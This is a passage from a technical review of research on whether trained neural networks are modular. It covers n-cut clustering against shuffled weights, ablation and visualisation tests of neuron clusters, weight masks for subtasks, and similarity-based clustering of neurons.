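Trained perceptrons usually have lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, but this alone does not show that the clusters are related to the task, because gradient descent or pruning might produce them whatever the data. Filan and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of perceptron on data they designed for the purpose. The n-cuts below are for twelve clusters in pruned networks unless otherwise stated.

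### Random images and random labels

The group made 28 × 28 images of random pixels and gave each image a random label from 0 to 9. A network can learn such labels only by memorising the label for each image. Networks trained on 60,000 images stayed at chance accuracy, about 10%, even after 1,000 epochs. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label.

| Training data | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
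|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images, 20 epochs before pruning | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, 1,000 epochs | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 images | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 images, with dropout | 21% | 10.22 | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

In the first row, pruning lowers the n-cut by almost a full point, but the shuffled copies have the same score. The whole drop therefore comes from having fewer connections, and neither gradient descent nor pruning produced any further clustering. The networks in the third row went through the same kind of training and pruning, but they had clearly lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies.

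The amount of training can't explain the difference. With 128 images per update, the networks that memorised went through about 4,800 updates, against roughly 19,000 for the networks in the first row. However, the experiment doesn't show whether clustering depends on correct answers or on large, consistent changes to the weights. The two occur together in ordinary training, but when labels are unlearnable, the updates largely pull in conflicting directions and the weights may stay close to their random starting values.

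The memorisation result also shows that a low n-cut relative to shuffles is not a sign that a network has broken its task into meaningful pieces. Random pixels contain no strokes, sleeves or other natural parts, yet the networks that memorised them had n-cuts 0.41 below their shuffles, compared with 0.30 for MNIST and 0.35 for Fashion-MNIST. Different clusters may have memorised different images, but the experiment did not test this.

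The networks trained with dropout are harder to interpret. Six of the ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, though average accuracy was only 21%. That may be an underestimate, because networks with dropout on MNIST were less accurate on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that the group measured training accuracy with half the neurons switched off.

Learning also does not guarantee clustering. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which divided each network into four clusters, included perceptrons trained on small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without dropout, they reached 65% accuracy on the training images, but only one of ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, training accuracy was only 43%, but nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

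### Keeping the wiring and moving the weights

Pruning might still produce the clustering if removing the smallest weights from a network that has learned something leaves a clustered pattern of connections. The strengths of the surviving weights would then not matter. The stricter shuffle can test this because it keeps the pattern of connections and moves only the surviving weights.

The table shows the 2020 paper's per-network figures averaged over ten networks, with four clusters and 320 shuffles of each kind.

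| Perceptrons | Trained | Wiring kept | Ordinary shuffle | Networks below all wiring-kept shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 | 7 of 10 |

With dropout, the wiring accounts for about two thirds of the gap between trained networks and ordinary shuffles on MNIST and about three quarters on Fashion-MNIST. The placement of strong and weak connections accounts for the rest.

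Without dropout, the two datasets gave different results. On MNIST, the wiring was less clustered than chance in nine of the ten networks, so all of the clustering came from the strengths of the connections. Pruning therefore doesn't generally leave clustered wiring, although it appeared to in the networks that the group chose as representative. On Fashion-MNIST, the wiring was more clustered than chance on average, but no network had a lower n-cut than all the copies that shared its wiring. Scores varied a lot among some of those copies, which makes that test hard to pass.

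### Two images at once

If clustering depends on learning, some tasks may encourage it more than others. Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. They built datasets in which independent computation would be useful and close variants in which it would not.

Each picture in the "halves" datasets is 28 × 28 and contains two images, squeezed to half their width and placed side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, which is the label. Either half is enough to determine the label, so there is little reason to process the halves separately. In the other version, the two classes are chosen independently and the label is the last digit of their sum. For example, a 7 beside a 5 has the label 2, because the sum is 12. Here a network could devote some neurons to each half and combine the results at the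 end.

Convolutional networks needed a different arrangement because they apply the same filters across the whole image and so would treat both halves alike. For these "stack" datasets, the group put the two images in separate input channels, like the blue and green channels of a colour picture. Each cell below gives the n-cut of the trained networks, followed by the mean n-cut of their shuffles.

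| Dataset and network | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves, perceptron | 8.92 / 9.04 | 8.46 / 9.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST halves, perceptron | 8.45 / 8.80 | 8.64 / 9.05 |
| MNIST stacks, convolutional | 10.35 / 9.97 | 10.23 / 10.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST stacks, convolutional | 10.33 / 10.11 | 9.95 / 9.99 |

The MNIST halves fit the prediction well. The gap between trained networks and shuffles is 0.72 when the digits are independent and only 0.11 when they match. If the perceptron consisted of two unconnected networks, one per digit, each with six clusters and no more clustered than shuffled weights, its n-cut would be the sum of two six-cluster scores. Shuffled MNIST networks average about 2.04 for four clusters and 4.71 for seven, so six clusters would score roughly 3.8 and the two networks together about 7.6. The networks trained on independent digits score 8.46, a little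 under halfway from their shuffles' score to 7.6. They could not split completely, because the addition needs both digits.

On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on matching images have lower raw n-cuts than those trained on independent images, the reverse of the expected result. But their shuffled copies also have lower n-cuts, by 0.25. The sizes of their weights favour a low score wherever the weights are placed, which hides the effect of the arrangement. The tasks also differ in difficulty, with about 94% accuracy for matching images and 72% for independent ones, so the weights may well differ for reasons unrelated to separability. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained on independent images are again more clustered, but only slightly, with n-cuts 0.41 below the shuffles compared with 0.35 for matching images.

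The effect is weaker still in the convolutional networks. Those trained on independent images had lower n-cuts than those trained on matching ones in every comparison, before and after pruning, by between 0.12 and 0.38. But none of the pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and only four of the ten unpruned networks trained on independent images did. This may be partly because the graph omits the input channels, where the two images are separate, and the final layers, where the network could add up the classes.

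The experiments compare scores but do not check whether the clusters follow the boundary between the two images, and low scores are weak evidence of whether they do. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how strongly the modules of a simple network were separated and found that only extreme separation made them specialise in different subtasks.

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested directly whether networks separate unrelated parts of a task. They first trained networks on a task with four binary inputs, in which two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two outputs only on the rest. To measure how strongly an input was connected to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between the two and added up the products. After ordinary training, networks with one hidden layer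 had significantly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, although they had learned the task perfectly.

Patil and colleagues pruned networks that saw two MNIST digits side by side and had ten outputs for each digit. They removed first neurons and then connections in small steps, retraining each time, until removing more would have reduced accuracy. In 33 of 36 trials, with various widths, depths and random initializations, pruning left two completely separate modules.

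That task never requires the network to combine the digits. When the outputs depended on both digits, the method usually found a module for each output, but it found separate modules for the two digits only in the deeper networks, and the middle layers were mostly left undivided. The simpler task produced much cleaner separation than any of the halves experiments, probably because its outputs were separate and pruning went as far as each network allowed instead of stopping at 90%. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reported that training that favours sparse networks can produce functional modules in networks that learn several tasks, even when they aren't designed to be modular.

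### Polynomials with shared terms

Subtasks can also be shared between outputs. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons to take two random numbers, x and y, and compute 512 polynomials at once. Each polynomial is the sum of a different subset of nine terms, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The terms are products of powers of x and y with exponents of 0, 1 or 2, such as xy or x²y². Each of the eight non-constant terms appears in 256 polynomials, so it would be efficient to compute each term once and reuse it.

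The pruned networks trained on the polynomials had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffles. This gap of 1.29 is more than four times the gap for ordinary MNIST. The effect of the L1 and L2 penalties on clustering also evidently depends on the data. On MNIST, a pruned network with an L1 penalty had a far higher n-cut than its shuffles, but on the polynomials it had a much lower one, 6.67 compared with 8.47.

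It is less clear that the shared terms caused the low scores. These networks had two inputs and 512 outputs, while the MNIST networks had 784 inputs and ten outputs, and there was no control task with as many outputs but without shared terms. An average polynomial also contains half of the terms, so the outputs do not fall into one group per term.

### Mixtures of two datasets

The group's original idea was that different regions of a network process different kinds of input. If so, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either alone. They mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of images of white vertical lines on a black background, labeled by the number of lines. In one mixture, every class contained examples from both datasets. In the other, LINES supplied classes 0 to 4 and MNIST supplied 5 to 9.

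The prediction failed. Without dropout, the n-cut was 7.36 for LINES, 7.96 for the mixture with shared classes, 8.26 for the mixture with separate classes, and 8.88 for MNIST. The order was the same with dropout. The group cautioned that LINES is very artificial, and that networks trained on it with dropout classified only 30% of new images correctly.

The earlier paper also mixed MNIST with CIFAR-10, and there the prediction held. With four clusters and no dropout, the n-cuts were 2.00 and 2.06 for the two datasets alone, 1.82 for the mixture with shared classes and 1.59 for the mixture with separate classes. The paper called its overall results ambiguous and suggested that these natural images might be the more representative case. The 2021 paper left out the CIFAR-10 mixtures. Neither paper compared the mixtures with shuffled copies, so the differences in n-cut could come from the sizes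 of the weights, as with the Fashion-MNIST halves.

Filan later concluded that clustering is associated with lower training error, but that no simple theory predicts which datasets produce it. The best-supported explanation is that clustering requires learning, although the CIFAR-10 perceptrons show that learning alone is not enough. Separable subtasks increase clustering somewhat, mainly in perceptrons. The mixtures do not reliably support the idea that networks form separate regions for separate kinds of input.

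## Whether clusters found in image classifiers do separate jobs

An n-cut measures how neurons are connected, not what they do. To test whether clusters do separate jobs, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the neurons of several image classifiers. They then studied groups of neurons by switching them off and, separately, by searching for images that excite them.

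Hod and colleagues started from an idealised modular network, in which the overall task requires every subtask, only one group of neurons performs each subtask, and no group performs more than one. Switching off a group should then seriously harm the network's performance, because no other neurons can replace it. They call this property importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to related features of an image, because they all work on the same subtask. This second property is called coherence. Both are only proxies, since a group could have them without doing a job a person could name.

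### Groups and random controls

The researchers used two kinds of graph. The weight graph was the one Filan and colleagues had used for their n-cuts. In the activation graph, the weight of the edge between two neurons was their squared rank correlation. To compute it, one ranks each neuron's values over many images, correlates the two sets of ranks, and squares the result. Ranks capture any steadily rising relationship, not only a straight line, and squaring makes neurons that move in opposite directions also count as closely related.

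The researchers clustered each graph either as a whole or one layer at a time, using only the connections between that layer and the neighbouring layers. They used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet networks.

A cluster found in the whole graph can span several layers, so the researchers cut it into single-layer pieces and tested each piece separately. To control for size and depth, they compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. But the experiment never switches off a whole multi-layer cluster, so it can't establish whether such a cluster works as a unit.

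They took four measurements of each piece, the first for importance and the others for coherence:

- The accuracy drop is how much test accuracy falls when all weights into and out of the piece are set to zero.
- The class range is the largest drop for any single class minus the smallest. It is large when the damage falls on particular classes.
- The visualisation score comes from adjusting the pixels of an image, step by step, to make the piece's activations as large as possible in total. It is high when one image can strongly excite the whole piece.
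- The output entropy is how undecided the network is about the class of that synthetic image. It is low when the image clearly belongs to one class.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

To combine the pieces of a network into one number, the researchers ranked each piece among the 20 groups made up of itself and its 19 random counterparts. They turned the rank into a percentile p, which is 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second, and 0.975 for last. The Fisher statistic for n pieces is

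F = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

If the pieces were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. A piece in first place contributes 3.69 to the average and a piece in last place only 0.025, so F is much more sensitive to very good ranks than to very bad ones.

The effect measure uses the size of the difference instead of the rank. If x is the measurement for a piece and μ is the mean for its random counterparts, the effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ) over all pieces. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is 1 when the pieces match their random counterparts.

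The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose half the pieces do three times as much damage as random groups and rank first, while the other half do no damage and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then about 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, which would suggest less damage than random groups, even though the pieces do 50% more on average. This happens because a harmless piece scores 0, while even the most vital piece can't score above 2. An effect below 1 therefore describes the typical piece, not the total damage.

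### Important pieces, but often unimportant typical ones

The table gives results for clusters found in the whole graph. The Fisher statistics for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are averages over five networks.

| Network | Graph | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualisation: Fisher | Visualisation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| MNIST perceptron | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
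| MNIST convolutional | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| MNIST convolutional | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18 | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
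| ImageNet ResNet-18 | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Including the layer-by-layer clusterings, there were 20 combinations of network and method. The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly above chance in 19 of them, so clustering finds unusually important groups of neurons. But the effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in only five: all four clusterings of VGG-16, and the weight clusters of the perceptron shown in the table. An effect of 1.12 corresponds to roughly a quarter more damage than with a random group.

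The results disagree most for the CIFAR-10 VGG. Its weight clusters include more highly important pieces than expected by chance, but an effect of 0.68 corresponds to a piece that does only about half the damage of a random group. Many of these clusters are not working parts of the network.

A plausible explanation is that the L2 penalty used to train these networks effectively disconnected some neurons, as it had in some perceptrons, and that these neurons formed their own clusters. Hod and colleagues also trained VGGs without the penalty or dropout, and the effect measure for the same kind of cluster was 1.03. But they removed both at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of dropout.

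The n-cut would have been a poor predictor of which networks contain important clusters. Unpruned perceptrons and unpruned CIFAR-10 VGGs both contain them, yet their n-cuts did not differ clearly from those of their shuffled copies.

### Shared features, rarely classes

The visualisation score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 combinations. For this test, VGG-19, another ImageNet network, replaced ResNet-18. The main exceptions were the small convolutional networks, which had no significant results. The activation clusters of the CIFAR-10 VGG had the highest Fisher statistics, 2.34 for the whole graph and 2.67 layer by layer. A single image could excite a typical piece about twice as strongly as a random group.

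The method itself partly produces this result, because neurons that an activation graph groups together are likely to respond to the same images. Weight graphs contain no information about images, so their results are more informative, but the differences are smaller. The best case was the layer-by-layer weight clusters of VGG-19, with a Fisher statistic of 2.23 and excess excitation of only about 20%.

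The pieces almost never showed coherence by class. The class range was significantly above chance in two of 20 combinations, both of them weight clusterings of the CIFAR-10 VGG. The higher of the two Fisher statistics was 2.12, with an effect of only 0.41. These two results are doubtful evidence of class-specific work, because the range is not adjusted for total damage, and a piece whose removal does great damage to the network will often have a large range. In VGG-16, switching off a piece did more damage than switching off random neurons, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes, with a Fisher statistic of 0.49. Output entropy was significant in four of 20 combinations and never had a Fisher statistic above 1.23.

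The more coherent pieces most likely respond to features that many classes share. That would also fit the ablation results for VGG-16, since losing a widely used feature should hurt performance on many classes.

Weight graphs and activation graphs did about equally well overall, as did whole-network and layer-by-layer clustering. The researchers had thought weight graphs might do worse. The number of clusters mattered little in the CIFAR-10 VGG. The Fisher statistic for the importance of its weight clusters was 1.85 with 8 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16.

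### Copies of the same neuron

Some of these results could simply reflect redundancy. If a layer contains several near-copies of a neuron, either graph is likely to put them in the same cluster. An image that excites one copy will then excite the others. Switching off all the copies will do more damage than switching off random neurons, because that usually leaves some copies working.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think redundancy is not the whole explanation. First, clustering by activations should find copies better than clustering by weights, but activation clusters were not reliably more important or coherent than weight clusters. Second, VGGs trained without dropout or an L2 penalty should contain fewer copies, but they still had important clusters, with Fisher statistics of 1.27 for weights and 1.48 for activations. The first reason is weak for the CIFAR-10 VGG's visualisation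 scores, which were much better for activation clusters than for weight clusters.

A smaller experiment comes closer to identifying a cluster's job. Hod and colleagues clustered the first-layer neurons of perceptrons trained to add two digits placed side by side, and drew each cluster as an image of its correlations with the pixels. The networks' n-cuts did not show whether the clusters follow the boundary between the digits. In the images, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture, and random groups of neurons did so less. This is good evidence that clusters can match a natural division of the task, though only in the first layer, where neurons receive the pixels directly.

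The researchers present their tests as a way to screen networks for groups of neurons worth studying, since the tests don't identify what a group does. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper by the same team (Casper, Hod and colleagues), puts the conclusion more strongly, describing image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". That description fits the Fisher statistics better than the effect measures.

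### Modules without specialisation

Even obvious modules may not do separate jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* describes networks whose modules specialised only when they were extremely separated. Each network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received an image of one digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether their sum was odd or even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd.

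The researchers controlled the modularity by choosing p, the share of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For these networks,

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

so the maximum is 0.5, when the modules are disconnected. At p = 1/9, Q is 0.4, which is well within the range Newman and Girvan found typical of networks with strong communities. Yet even above 0.4 the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits, according to three measures that included ablation. A researcher who had only the graph would have seen two clear modules and could easily have assumed that each recognised one digit.

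### Finding the weights that do a given job

One can also start from a job and look for the parts that do it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) do this with individual weights, because neurons can be mere "wires". Two jobs can pass through the same neuron using different weights, but a clustering of neurons has to put that neuron in one group. The researchers freeze a trained network and learn a mask that removes as many weights as possible while keeping the network accurate on one subtask. They count a solution as modular if the network uses different weights for different functions and reuses the same weights whenever a function recurs.

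The networks often used separate weights for different jobs but did not reuse weights when the same job came up twice. One network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Removing the weights needed for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%, so the network had learned addition twice. Networks that had to either add or multiply the same pair of numbers separated the two operations less cleanly. In one of these, removing the weights needed for multiplication also reduced accuracy on addition to 20%. Whether two jobs shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on how similar they were. A graph score might have detected two clusters in the double-addition network, but it would not have shown that both performed addition.

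Training masks also revealed the class-specific parts that clustering had almost entirely missed. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to remove the weights needed only for the tenth. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in a 110-layer ResNet, with little loss of accuracy on the others. Accuracy on the omitted class fell more with dropout, which is consistent with dropout's effect on the n-cuts of pruned perceptrons.

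These results are compatible with those of Hod and colleagues. The masks are trained with class labels and can select single weights, while the clusters are found without labels and consist of whole channels. A channel that serves many classes can still have some weights that matter for only one of them. The masks are biased, because their training doesn't penalise mistakes on the missing class and so doesn't favour keeping weights that help only that class. But they were stable, since two masks trained for the same pair of classes in the same network overlapped by 93% on average.

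Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, extended the method to the intermediate steps of a task. They trained networks to pick out the one image in four where a shape was not both inside another and touching it, then looked for separate subnetworks that detected "inside" and "touching". In both a ResNet-50 and a small language model, removing a subnetwork often harmed its own step more than the other step. But the results were mixed, and three of the patterns in the ResNet did not differ significantly from those in randomly initialised networks. More recently, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* extracted subnetworks for different rules, including arithmetic on pairs of digit images. Each subnetwork was more accurate on its own rule than on the others, but they also shared some structure.

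### Keeping the decisions while separating the parts

A stricter test is whether the separated parts can together replace the original network. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) make one part for each class by masking whole neurons or channels, and use the part with the highest score to determine the prediction. They then check the 20% of inputs on which the original network has the smallest gap between its top two classes, since these lie near its decision boundaries, where predictions are easiest to change. To pass, the combined parts must give a different prediction from the original on at most 10% of these inputs. Any two parts may share at most half of the units that either uses, and each part must be at least 30% smaller than the original.

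Only one of the four combinations of network and dataset passed. A small version of the language model BERT, trained to sort texts into 14 categories, had 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.363. The same kind of model failed on news stories in four categories, with 21% disagreement. The two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 and a DeiT transformer, also failed. The paper's abstract says that language models "largely preserve" their decision boundaries, which overstates the result because only one of the two language models passed.

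The condition on overlap is also easy to meet. Each part of the successful model kept half the units, and two random halves of a network have an overlap of about one third. The parts are therefore no more separate than random halves, although together they preserve the model's decisions. They are far from the nearly independent subsystems Simon described.

Still, the test needs both conditions. When Lee and colleagues made the parts of the successful model with a standard pruning method instead, disagreement fell below 1%, but the overlap rose to 0.994, so the 14 parts were nearly identical. In both image classifiers, masking whole channels or neurons gave parts that were separate enough to pass a test of structure alone, but together they changed too many of the original decisions.

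## Neurons grouped by what drives them and by what they affect

A module can be a group of neurons that connect to each other or a group of neurons that play the same role. The n-cut of a weight graph is based on the first meaning. Under the second meaning, two neurons belong together if they have similar connections, respond to similar inputs or have similar effects on the output, even if no signal passes between them.

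A small network with two layers shows the difference. Inputs a and b each connect to hidden neurons p and q, while inputs c and d each connect to r and s. All eight connections have weight 1. Grouping by connection gives two modules, {a, b, p, q} and {c, d, r, s}, with a Q of 0.5. Grouping by role gives four groups, {a, b}, {c, d}, {p, q} and {r, s}, because the two neurons in each pair have identical connections. This second division has a Q of −0.25 on the weight graph, worse than leaving the graph whole, because every edge runs between groups.

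### Neurons with the same connections

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) grouped neurons within each layer that tend to connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. They argued that ordinary community detection suits layered networks badly because it looks for groups with many internal edges, and neurons in the same layer have no edges between them. Their method counts a weight as a connection if its absolute size reaches a threshold. It then alternates between estimating which neighbours each group's connections lead to and re-estimating the probability that each neuron belongs to each group.

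To compute Q, they built a second graph, in which the weight between two neurons is the number of neurons that connect to both. In the small network above, this graph has one edge of weight 2 inside each role group and no other edges. The same four role groups in the same network now have a Q of 0.75 instead of −0.25.

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data generated by three separate networks, each with 15 neurons per layer. They trained a single network with 45 neurons per layer on all the data, and the method correctly split the trained network into three. They then added links between the generating networks, each joining a whole group in one layer to a group in the next. With up to seven links, the method still found almost the right groups. The same team's *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) added a way to relate each group to particular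 inputs and outputs, and again recovered three independent networks.

These tests show that the method can find separate parts when the data contain them, but they leave open whether networks trained on ordinary data have such parts. Q was also an unreliable guide to how well a network had learned. On the three-part data, networks with higher Q often had lower error on new examples, with a correlation as strong as −0.61, but under one setting the correlation was 0.04. On real statistics for 1,905 Japanese municipalities, it was −0.028.

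### Similar responses and similar effects

Watanabe and colleagues' method uses incoming and outgoing connections together. Lange and colleagues separate the incoming and outgoing sides, and measure similarity from the network's behaviour instead of its weights. Their upstream measures compare how two neurons respond to inputs, and their downstream measures compare how changes in the two neurons affect the output.

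One upstream measure is the absolute covariance of the two neurons' activations. The other is input sensitivity:

Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) |Σ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ)|, summed over all K images and all pixels p

Here ∂hᵢ/∂xₚ is the rate at which neuron i's activation changes when pixel p changes slightly. The similarity is high when the same pixels move both neurons. Output sensitivity, a downstream measure, has the same form but looks the other way:

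Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) |Σ (∂y_c/∂hᵢ)(∂y_c/∂hⱼ)|, summed over all K images and all classes c

Here y_c is the network's score for class c, so the similarity is high when both neurons affect the same scores. The second downstream measure uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. It records how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other's activation.

Each of the four measures also has a normalised version, making eight measures in all. The normalised version divides Sᵢⱼ by the square root of SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ, which puts every similarity between 0 and 1.

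Clustering neurons by input sensitivity can give completely different groups from clustering them by output sensitivity. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, x and y, and outputs their sum and their difference. Hidden neurons 1 and 2 carry x, and neurons 3 and 4 carry y. Neurons 1 and 3 feed the sum, while 2 and 4 feed the difference. Input sensitivity gives the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while output sensitivity gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each division has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph, the highest possible for two clusters. The weight graph is a ring of eight nodes with no natural division.

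### From similarities to clusters

Lange and colleagues clustered each hidden layer separately. They removed each neuron's similarity to itself and treated the remaining similarities as edge weights, scaled to sum to 1. They then searched for the division with the highest Q in two stages:

1. A spectral method splits the layer in two according to the signs in an eigenvector, then tries to split each part again. It keeps a split only if Q rises.
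2. A random search picks one neuron at a time and reassigns it, favouring clusters that give a high Q but sometimes accepting a lower one. It remembers the best division it has found.

Both stages improved the result. The search could use as many clusters as neurons but rarely used more than six in a layer of 64.

The networks were perceptrons trained on MNIST. The table gives the range of each setting, with the number of values in brackets.

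| | Standard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 of 64 neurons | 2 of 256 neurons | 5 of 64 neurons |
| L2 penalty | 0.00001 to 0.1 (9) | 0.00001 to 0.1 (5) | 0.00001 to 0.1 (5) |
| L1 penalty | 0.00001 to 0.01 (7) | 0.00001 to 0.01 (4) | 0.00001 to 0.01 (4) |
| Dropout | 5% to 70% (14) | 10% to 60% (6) | 10% to 60% (6) |
| Runs per setting | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Networks trained | 270 | 45 | 45 |

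The networks with an L1 penalty or dropout also had the weakest L2 penalty. The researchers discarded networks with less than 80% accuracy, leaving 249 of 270 in the standard experiment. They used untrained networks of the same design as a baseline, which is a weaker comparison than shuffled copies.

### What raised Q

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, although the researchers had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The increase was clearest for the upstream measures and stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second.

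An L2 penalty also raised Q. The researchers had expected it to make no difference, because the sum of squared weights stays the same when a rotation mixes the neurons together, while clusters depend on the individual neurons. An L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect, much like that of L2, although they had expected it to separate groups by removing connections. In these networks, the two penalties left similar shares of the weights close to zero.

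In the wide networks, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the penalties was much smaller. A stronger L1 penalty began to raise Q on the downstream measures, though penalties that were only a little too strong ruined accuracy. In the deep networks, dropout's advantage on the upstream measures was larger than in the standard networks. Dropout affected upstream Q most in the early layers and downstream Q most in the later ones.

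### Two families of clusters

Lange and colleagues compared four upstream and four downstream measures in every layer of every network. For each pair of measures, they scored how well the clusters from one predicted those from the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their colour maps of the average scores show good agreement within each family and little between the two. The pattern was the same in the wide and deep networks, and normalising the similarities generally made little difference.

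Low agreement between two measures' clusters may not reflect a real difference if a graph has many divisions with almost the same Q. The researchers therefore added a transfer test, which applies each measure's clusters to the other measure's graph and averages the two values of Q. In the sum-and-difference network, the transferred clusters have a Q of −0.5, the lowest possible, so the disagreement there is real. The test also broadly confirmed the split between the families in the MNIST networks.

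The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training, while the downstream measures agreed about as much in untrained networks as in trained ones. Much of the downstream agreement follows from the mathematics. In a rectifier network, small changes in a hidden neuron change the class scores proportionally, so both downstream measures come from the same derivatives of those scores and differ only in how they weight the classes. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence of learned modules. Training slightly increased agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but it remained low.

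The modules of such a layer therefore depend on how one defines similarity between neurons, and two divisions can differ without either being mistaken. Researchers need upstream clusters to find where a network represents a feature of the image, and downstream clusters to find which neurons jointly push it towards an answer.

The disagreement is also evidence against near-decomposability in these networks. If a layer contained separate subsystems, the neurons in each would respond only to that subsystem's inputs and affect only its outputs, so both families should find the boundary between them. They should agree in this way on the networks that Patil and colleagues pruned into two unconnected halves, one per digit. Training on single MNIST digits is much less likely to divide a network, and Lange and colleagues doubt that the task has a meaningful modular solution. They think the families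 may agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

### Copies that raise Q

Lange and colleagues warn that Q is "only a quantitative proxy for truly modular design principles". A high Q in a similarity graph means that the similarities fall into blocks, but each block doesn't necessarily solve a smaller problem.

They also question whether Q has the right chance level here, since it assumes that edges are placed at random, whereas similarities constrain one another. For example, if two neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so some clustering is built into the similarity measure.

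Copies of neurons are a more serious problem. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how to split a neuron without changing what the network computes, by giving each copy the original's incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights among the copies. This method can be used to test whether copying alone can raise Q.

In a layer of four neurons where every pair has a normalised similarity of 0.1, no division has a Q above zero. Replacing each neuron with 16 copies that share its outgoing weights equally gives a layer of 64 neurons, as in the standard experiment, and leaves the network's output unchanged. Each neuron now has a similarity of 1 to its 15 other copies and 0.1 to the remaining 48 neurons, so 15/19.8, or 76%, of the edge weight lies inside the four groups of copies. Q rises to 0.76 − 0.25 = 0.51, well within the range that Newman and Girvan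 found typical of strong communities, although the network has gained no new function and no new separation between functions.

The sum-and-difference network has the same weakness. Neurons 1 and 2 have identical incoming weights, as do neurons 3 and 4. Merging each pair and adding up the outgoing weights leaves one neuron for x and one for y, and the network still computes the sum and difference. But the two remaining neurons have no similarity on either measure, so both sets of clusters disappear.

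Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout raises Q by making the neurons in each cluster near-copies of one another, so that if dropout removes one, another can supply similar information. They based this on the finding that Q went up while the number of clusters barely changed, which means the contrast between clusters must have grown. The inference is plausible but indirect, since neurons can become more correlated without becoming interchangeable.

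Other work supports it more directly. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, showed mathematically that dropout in the last hidden layer adds a penalty to the training error, at least for networks with one output and a squared error. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the neurons' squared contributions to the output. If one neuron contributes 1, the sum is 1, but if ten copies contribute 0.1 each, the sum is 0.1. Dropout therefore favors networks that spread a contribution over several copies of a neuron.

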